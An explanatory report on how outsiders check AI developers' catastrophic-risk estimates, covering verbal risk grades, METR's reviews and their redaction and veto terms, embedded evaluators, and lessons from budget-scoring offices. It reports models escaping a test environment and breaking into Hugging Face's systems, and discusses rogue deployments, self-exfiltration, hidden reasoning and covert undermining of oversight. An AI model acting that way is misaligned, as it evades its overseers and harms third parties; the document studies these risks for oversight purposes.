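# Independent Re-estimation and Adversarial Review of AI Developers' Risk Figures

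## What a developer's risk figure is and what checking it involves

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish assessments of how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the loss of human control over an AI. A developer's *risk figure* is the probability, or the expected size, that the company states for a defined harm over a defined period. Developers so far mostly use graded words such as "low", which are best read as very coarse figures. *Independent re-estimation* means producing a second figure for the same harm without relying on the developer's calculation. *Adversarial review* means assigning people to find where the developer's case is too optimistic. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and budget offices have done this kind of work for decades, but it is new for AI, and most of the material is recent. Anthropic, the company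 behind the Claude models, published the first Risk Report under its current safety policy in February 2026.

### What a figure has to specify

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm together with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses this definition, which it takes from international safety standards. A risk figure therefore needs more than a percentage. Anyone checking the figure needs to know which harm it refers to, over what period, from which systems, and whether it gives the whole risk or only the part that the developer adds.

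The best-known figures for AI risk leave most of this unspecified. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (both reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). These are opinions about AI as a whole, so a test of one company's product could provide little evidence against them. A survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland specifies a harm and a period, but does not refer to any particular developer's systems. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the survey yielded a one-in-five chance that within five years AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions.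 The safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, defines a harm but gives no probability for it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that the framework sets thresholds of expected deaths and economic damage for a "catastrophic" misuse event.

Two honest estimates of risk can differ widely because they define the harm differently. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and expressly declines to adopt the definitions in statutes such as California's. A reviewer who counted every attack with fifty deaths would reach a higher figure from the same beliefs about the world. For sabotage by AI models, the report gives a relative number. Anthropic prioritizes versions of the threat that would raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by, for example, half or more.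 Converting that into a probability requires the *baseline*, the level of risk without the AI system in question. An increase of half adds 1 percentage point to a baseline of 2%, but 0.1 percentage points to a baseline of 0.2%.

The summary table in the same report gives no time period for its grades. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a reader might take each grade to cover the time until the next report, or everything that could ever follow from the models in use. The risk could differ by a large factor between these two readings.

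On the systems covered Anthropic is clearer. It assesses its activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally.

Absolute and marginal risk figures need to be distinguished carefully because Anthropic defines the terms in its own way. It uses *marginal* risk to mean the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and *absolute* risk to mean the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, Anthropic's marginal risk from misuse is close to zero, because a second model gives attackers little *uplift* (the increase in what they can do because they have the AI system), but the absolute risk is unchanged. Forecasts can separate risks in a similar way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters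 estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity from any source, and then of one on that scale that AI directly causes. For many questions they also considered specific scenarios of AI progress, which lets the institute isolate part of the risk that fast progress adds.

### What developers publish now

In February 2026 Anthropic graded the risk from four threats. It rated both sabotage by its models and chemical and biological weapons of known kinds "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research and development "very low", and novel chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

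The grade for misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, has a longer history. A pilot report that Anthropic released in October 2025 put sabotage risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview put the misalignment grade at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, because the summary had "low" where the body had "very low". In August, the company raised the grade to "low".

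Anthropic attributes the August change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, in which models had broken into real systems. Yet the company also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). So the grade seems to combine the result of an argument with a margin in case the argument is wrong. Including a margin is sensible, but when the grade is given only in words, readers cannot tell how big the margin is or whether the next report keeps it.

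The August report is more formal than its predecessor. In it, Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. Total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations despite safeguards. Anthropic divides this total into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through unlisted pathways, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. The listed pathways include poisoning the training data of future models and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

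The part that runs through the listed pathways then splits by type of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be "pervasive", showing up across a broad range of inputs, or "context-dependent", showing up only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each type the company multiplies three risk factors, which are simply the quantities that go into a risk figure:

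covered risk = sum over the three types of (P × H × U)

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm left unmitigated. Anthropic makes claims in words instead of giving numbers.

| Type of misalignment | P: probability | H: expected harm | U: share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high (already observed) | low | low |
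| Unknown, pervasive | very low | no separate grade | somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | low, taken together with harm | see left | low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this factoring an accounting identity, true by definition and useful if you could measure the pieces. Grading the pieces in words makes that harder than it needs to be. Two "low" factors multiply to one in a hundred if "low" means one in ten, but to one in ten thousand if it means one in a hundred. A reader who accepts every claim in the table can still be wrong about the product by a factor of a hundred, and nothing in the table would reveal the error. Verbal grades also cause trouble when risks are added. Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this alone keeps the total from falling below "low", whatever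 the covered pathways contribute.

His more serious objection is that U, the share unmitigated, should be estimated on the assumption that P has come true. If a pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows of it, detection has already failed, and a developer that failed to detect a problem has probably not mitigated it either, so "somewhat low" looks optimistic. Much of the case also depends on one premise, that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The estimates of the factors can therefore be wrong together, and multiplying them makes them look more independent than they are.

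No developer appears to have published a numeric probability that its own systems will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) introduced its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but they rate risk with adjectives. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds.

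The percentages that developers publish are usually test results, not estimates of risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on a hacking exercise on which GPT-5 had scored 27% a few months before, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's labels "high" and "critical" are levels of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and the coding company Magic for their emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, but a benchmark score is at most an input to one risk factor.

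A range such as "between 0.01% and 1%" conveys as much uncertainty as a description in words, and a reviewer can still do arithmetic with it. It also addresses the reasonable objection that a single figure such as "0.1%" suggests more precision than the developer has.

### Why a second opinion is wanted

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so the people who approve the figure also run the business that it could slow down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency of the Risk Reports but observes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A developer can also miss things. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate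 the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts that its staff read. But Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered these platforms, and the company has since changed its February grade for biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks that other, undiscovered problems of this kind are more likely. An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that the reasoning in the February section on automated research did not adequately support its "very low" grade.

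### A figure built from factors

As an example of what a check would examine, suppose a developer multiplies four assumed numbers to estimate the risk that someone will misuse its models for a catastrophic attack.

| Risk factor | Developer's value | Running product, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors who try | 20 a year | 20 |
| Chance that each gets past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then completing the work | 0.05 | 0.02 |
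| Chance that the result is catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The result is 0.001 expected catastrophic events a year. For rare events, the expected number is nearly equal to the probability of at least one event. If events arrive independently, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.1%. Over ten years at the same rate, it is about 1%. The approximation is poor for larger values. For example, one expected event a year corresponds to a probability of about 63%, not 100%.

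Each chance in the table is conditional on the row above it. The 0.05 for completing the work applies to people who have already beaten the safeguards, who are probably more skilled than the average person who tries. A study of ordinary volunteers would therefore be the wrong source for this value. The risk figure counts every catastrophe that attackers cause with the model's help, including any they would have caused without it, so it does not measure how much risk the model adds.

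*Quantitative AI risk assessment* gives two reasons for estimating factors rather than guessing 0.1% directly. First, some older studies suggest that experts judge better when they estimate the factors separately, although it is uncertain whether this carries over to AI. Second, a model built from factors shows both how large the risk is and where it comes from, which a developer needs to know to decide which safeguard to improve.

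### Four ways to check it

A reviewer can begin by examining the argument, without redoing the arithmetic, and ask what evidence supports the 0.02 and whether the list of factors leaves anything out. In the invented model, every attacker has to get past the safeguards, so the model omits a contractor who works with the filters off. A reviewer will notice this omission only by comparing the model with the company's actual practices. But this kind of check often ends in a verdict like "not adequately supported", which a decision-maker may not know how to use.

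Recalculation keeps the developer's formula and changes the inputs. The example simply multiplies its factors, so tripling any one of them triples the result, and a reviewer who doubts the 0.02 can immediately see how much a different value would change the risk figure. This is quick and shows which disagreements matter. However, recalculation also keeps every mistake in the formula. The example formula leaves out the contractor, and changing the value for the safeguards cannot correct that omission.

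Re-estimation starts again from separate evidence, using another model of how attacks happen or a panel of experts who have not seen the developer's answer. This can catch structural errors that recalculation would repeat. Independence is a matter of degree, however, because outsiders often depend on the developer for test results and usage data. A second figure built on the same flawed test will agree with the original because it shares the flaw. If the figures disagree, that alone does not show which is wrong.

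The remaining check is of the estimator's record, not the content of the case. If a developer's earlier estimates were typically too favourable by some amount, a reviewer can correct the new one by about that much, which is called an *optimism adjustment*. This requires *outturns*, meaning what actually happened, and for AI catastrophes there are almost none. The record has to come from smaller and more frequent events, such as how often attackers broke a safeguard that its developer had called robust. Anthropic's revision of its February weapons grade is one entry, since Anthropic later judged that grade a step too low, but one case isn't enough to calculate a typical error.

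## Who checks, what they may see and who controls publication

Outsiders depend on the developer for much of their evidence, so most checks of a risk figure begin with a negotiation over terms, and those terms affect how useful the result is to readers. The best-documented cases come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves).

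### A pilot with four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

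METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

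None of the four companies had the right to approve METR's public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its information. Each could also redact or anonymize non-public information about itself. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

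METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced its offer to let them withdraw quietly and smaller decisions such as how hard to push back on redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

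These concessions all push toward a milder report. The unwelcome half of the verdict, that small rogue deployments were plausible, is easier to believe than the reassuring half, because METR published it despite having reasons to soften it. Letting companies leave silently seems to me the more serious weakness, because a reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left. If companies with more to hide are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry is. Without comparisons, the report also can't serve as a check on any single developer's risk figure.

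### Who selects and who pays

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors fund it, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses significant free access to the companies' models. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with that much independent money can survive financially without a company's goodwill, but it still depends on the company for access to unreleased models. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download.

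Developers can also refuse particular reviewers. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company may have good reasons for this, but a developer that picks its reviewers can gradually come to favor those whose terms or conclusions it finds easier, even if it never asks a reviewer to change anything.

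### Access and time

Reviewers can find out more when they can ask questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also planned to test for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication.

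Other reviewers had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. A review like this can test whether an argument is coherent, but has to take most of the facts on trust. Reviewers may also be unable to test the final version of a model properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that this happened to the UK's AI Security Institute with the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which left the public relying on OpenAI's own assurances.

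Outside reviewers have had between days and months to do their work. In the summer of 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The reviewers could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees.

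More time improves a review's evidence but can make its findings late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models as of July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Such an outside opinion is much less useful after nearly four months.

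### Redactions and vetoes

In several earlier reviews, Anthropic could do more than remove secrets. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company had a general right to veto publication. METR accepted the veto while the process was a pilot, but wanted it to end. The terms have since changed, though not always in the same direction.

| METR publication | Company's power over the text | What happened |
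|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Publication review under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated R&D review, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of its own information; silent exit | Some supporting details removed |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor edits |
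| Automated R&D review, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes all redactions important to its conclusions |

A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose half of 100 reviews are critical and the company blocks 40 of those. Readers then see 10 critical reviews and 50 favorable ones, so the critical share falls from one in two to one in six.

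Nothing suggests that Anthropic used its veto this way. In May it let METR publish the judgment that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the work, that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review was never published. In this respect the veto was less opaque than the silent exit in the four-company pilot. Even an unused veto can have an effect, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a draft in advance.

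Redaction usually removes some of the reasons for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion in the report. METR judges a company's redactions by their scope, the stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material is relevant to METR's disagreements with the company. In March 2026 it examined five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report and thought that publishing the redacted material would have harmed the company somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding.

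In the 11-week study reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't recalculate the result without the redacted inputs.

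### Evaluators inside the company

One proposed remedy is the embedded assessment, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) define in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections. METR ran the first embedded assessment in AI in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR noted that some of these would have been very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

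Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and the alignment of the models. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator its reasons. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, then to government if those failed.

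More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter on the same subject in September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings.
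- Companies embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a few critical interests, and can speak to the board without a filter.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even after such conclusions.
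- Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include people who run evaluation organizations and would gain work from this, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their first condition permits an ordinary fee from the company, but it would raise questions about a firm like Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Readers would need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

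Embedding also has a drawback that better contract terms may not remove. METR's relationships affected its judgment calls in a pilot that lasted months, and an evaluator who shares an office with the company's staff indefinitely will have closer ones. Using several organizations, as the letter's signatories propose, would help, since each could notice where another had been too lenient.

The framework "Frontier AI Auditing", which has 47 co-authors, comes from AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels" and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315. From January 2028, this law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500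 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The audits will be mandatory, but the developer will still hire the auditor. A compliance audit is also narrower than re-estimation, because a company could follow all its procedures and still publish a risk figure that is far too low.

### The dispute over trade secrets

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Citing two people familiar with the discussions, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both wanted strict control until at least October 5. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators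 publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

The companies have a serious argument for limiting what evaluators see and publish. An embedded evaluator may see as much as a senior employee and then go to work with a rival. Even without any copied files, knowing which training method worked, or which expensive one failed, could save a competitor months. If rapid AI progress is part of the risk under review, publishing details that help rivals go faster could also increase that risk. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR has agreed that details in Anthropic's 2025 report would plausibly have benefited competitors. Evaluators can also be attacked. Attackers stole an access key for public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure,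 though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

This is a good argument for controlling facts and vetting people, but a much weaker one for controlling conclusions, since a rival can't copy anything from the sentence "the risk is higher than the company states". However, facts and conclusions can overlap, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. How much AI speeds up a company's research is commercially valuable information, and it is also central to judging the risk from automated research.

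Some protections do not change the text of a report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models and access only for the researchers directly involved. Charnock and colleagues add supervision, limits on what evaluators can take off-site, and cooling-off periods before they can work elsewhere. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Observation could make staff less candid in interviews. If the bar on working at two labs applied to whole organizations, it would be hard to repeat the four-company pilot with embedded teams.

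OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. A METR review published a week later was still subject to Anthropic's veto. METR had agreed to that engagement before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and expects different terms in future. Requiring sign-off from new firms is also a problem, because readers have no record by which to judge a new firm and so most need to know that its conclusions are its own.

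### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 findings about frontier models, and the researchers classified 211 of them as adverse results that may pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer. They found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

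The 86% is the share of findings for which the company did not publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. It would therefore include problems that a company fixed quietly. Companies have also reacted to METR's reviews in ways that this measure leaves out. Anthropic revised its sabotage report in early 2026 after METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. But those revisions improved the written case, which is different from making the model safer.

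Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, along with a plan and periodic progress reports. Outsiders could then tell whether a developer had made a change without announcing it or had declined to make it, which the public record rarely allows them to do now.

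## Standing scoring offices: the example of independent budget forecasting

METR has to agree terms with a company before each review, whereas the law that creates a standing scoring office also sets what it must estimate and gives it a right to the data. Governments have long run such offices for their budgets, since ministers who want to spend more or tax less have an interest in optimistic forecasts. Three that work in different ways are the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB).

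### How CBO scores a bill

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to the figures from the president's budget office. CBO has about 270 staff and publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, according to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (CBO, 2026). The law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves.

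A budget estimate starts from a baseline, a ten-year projection of federal spending and revenue if current laws generally stay in place. One exception, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office*, is that CBO assumes Congress will keep renewing its annual spending bills and raise them with inflation. Analysts then estimate how the bill would change spending and revenue relative to the baseline, based on its exact text rather than its sponsors' stated intentions.

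This requires assumptions about behavior. One 2020 bill would have given members of the armed forces more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. CBO (2025) estimated from limited information that 75% of those who delayed the decision would join. A conventional estimate includes responses like this but holds the size of the economy fixed. Congress sometimes also asks for a "dynamic" analysis, in which CBO estimates how the bill would change the economy and how that would affect the budget.

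CBO sometimes has to score rare events too. A 2023 railway bill would have created a fund to reimburse communities for responding to spills of hazardous material. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year. The invented misuse model also multiplies a frequency by a severity, but the Department of Transportation had records of spills.

CBO publishes a single figure near the middle of the likely outcomes and explains its basis. It consults the agencies that a bill affects but does not have to accept their answers. When the Indian Health Service said that a 2019 bill could require it to provide significantly more care to detained Native Americans, CBO also consulted congressional staff and another agency, and concluded that the provision would have no significant cost. CBO never recommends a policy. It stresses that its estimates are advisory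 and that the Budget Committees of Congress enforce the budget rules.

### The dispute over the baseline

A cost estimate is the difference between two projections, so changing the baseline changes the estimate even if the analysis of the bill stays the same. Senate Republicans used this in 2025 for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended tax cuts that would otherwise have expired. CBO estimated that, measured against current law, the act would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Senate Budget Committee's chair, Lindsey Graham, instead used a "current policy" baseline, in which the tax cuts continue anyway, so extending them cost nothing and the bill appeared to reduce deficits. CBO published estimates against both baselines, which let outsiders see how much of the apparent saving came from the choice of baseline.

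Similar choices affect debt projections. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026) compares CBO's projection that federal debt will reach 120% of GDP in 2036 with an alternative projection of 131%. Under the alternative, the whole 2025 act is permanent, tariff revenue comes only from legal tariffs, and expired health insurance subsidies are revived.

AI developers have a similar choice when they report marginal risk, which looks small against a baseline that already includes rivals' models. If every company reported only marginal risk, none of their figures would show the total risk.

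### The British and Dutch offices

The OBR produces the forecast that the British government uses. Only the Belgian and Dutch institutions share that role, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The Dutch arrangement is looser. Laura van Geest, a former director of the CPB, explained in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the Dutch government must use the CPB's economic forecast but makes its own budget forecast, which people can compare with the CPB's.

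| | CBO | OBR | CPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government must use its forecast | No | Yes, for economy and budget | Yes, for the economy only |
| Main horizon | 10 years | 5 years | 4 and 8 years |
| Who judges compliance with fiscal rules | Budget Committees | OBR | State Council |
| Costs election manifestos | No | No | Yes |

Van Geest thought she had been in an easier position than the OBR, because people blame whoever owns the official number. Douglas Elmendorf, her former counterpart at CBO, thought it crucial that its staff can make their own revenue projections, and said he would support giving the OBR the resources to do the same. An office that relies on a government's models can repeat the government's mistakes, just as a second AI risk figure can repeat a flaw in the developer's test.

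The Dutch manifesto costings also show how graded scales can be gamed. In the most recent round the CPB replaced decimals with up and down arrows, and the parties noticed that a change of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to earn one. Van Geest expects any system of colors or symbols to fail in this way, because someone has to set the boundaries between grades. A developer whose risk is near the border between "low" and the next grade has the same incentive to seek a small change that earns the better grade. Publishing the underlying number would make this much less rewarding.

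### What protects the offices

The leaders of the two chambers of Congress jointly appoint CBO's director for a four-year term. In Britain, the Treasury recruits the three people who run the OBR but needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss any of them. The OBR has a legal right to all government information it reasonably requires, and can demand explanations from the people who hold that information. CBO can obtain data from federal agencies under its own statute.

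CBO's publication rules are much stricter than those in most AI reviews. It publishes all its cost estimates and analytic reports, although it keeps preliminary advice confidential while a proposal is still private. If a requester withdraws a request for a report when the work is substantially complete, CBO still releases the report. In METR's four-company pilot, by contrast, a company could have withdrawn at the same stage without public notice.

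An office's funding is harder to protect. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that underfunding an office is a bigger danger than firing its head, because a firing is so visible. Her external review of the OBR recommended that a chancellor who wanted major cuts should at least have to inform the committee. The OBR has not had this problem so far. Its budget has risen 45% since 2021-22, according to a minister in the parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *OBR*.

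A government can also announce measures without asking for a forecast. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to intervene in the bond market, and within weeks Kwarteng had lost his job and his successor had reversed most of the cuts. The missing forecast was only one of the reasons. In 2024 Parliament changed the law so that the OBR can assess major tax and spending measures even if the Treasury has not asked it to.

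The OBR's most recent crisis, which was its own fault, began in November 2025, when outsiders gained access to its forecast before the official release. The OBR's investigation described this as the worst failure in its 15-year history (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, Jonathan Haskel, whom the Treasury Committee confirmed in July 2026. A veto over appointments evidently does not stop a government from leaving a post empty. In September the committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected calls to fundamentally reform the office's position or independence. An AI office would need much better security, because its secrets would stay valuable for longer than a budget forecast does.

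### How good the forecasts are

CBO and the OBR review their own errors every year, and the OBR is legally required to do so. For fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projections had been 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending. Its long-run average errors are 6% and 3%. Customs duties accounted for $119 billion of the $334 billion revenue error, because CBO assumes that existing policy will continue and the administration then raised tariffs. CBO reports the errors both with and without customs duties. The deficit error was 0.7% of GDP with them and 0.3% without.

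In a 2019 evaluation, CBO found that its deficit projections missed by an average of 1% of GDP for the coming budget year and 2% for the year five years after the current one. Overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled out. In a later evaluation, CBO (2024) found that its deficit projections had tended to be too high. Both evaluations also found that CBO's near-term errors were about as large as the administration's, which is some evidence against the idea that independence improves accuracy. However, an administration that knows CBO will publish a rival figure may be more careful with its own, and comparing the two records cannot reveal that effect.

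Some of CBO's errors are very large. Its May 2022 projection of the 2023 deficit, adjusted for later laws, was $1.0 trillion, and the actual deficit was about twice that. CBO told Congress that it had underestimated spending by $564 billion and overestimated revenue by $477 billion. It said the error, 3.9% of GDP, was more than three and a half times its average.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes a similar miss. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion. Tax receipts almost exactly matched the forecast, so nearly all of the difference was in spending. Part of it came from decisions the government made in the autumn, which the OBR does not try to predict, and part from inflation and interest rates that stayed higher than expected. The OBR had also underestimated how much the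 2022 rise in energy prices would raise other prices, and has since changed that assumption in its models. Scoring is most useful when it leads to corrections like this, which requires a forecast detailed enough to show which part was wrong.

These evaluations mostly assess projections of the whole budget. The estimated effect of a single bill is much harder to check, because once the bill passes nobody can observe what the budget would have been without it. CBO reviews its past cost estimates only when it has the necessary data. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report from the advocacy group OpenTheBooks, describes CBO's routine forecasts as generally reliable but its estimates for landmark laws, including the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, as very inaccurate. Estimates of uplift from AI present the same difficulty, because uplift is also a difference from a counterfactual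 that nobody can observe.

### Whether independence reduces optimism

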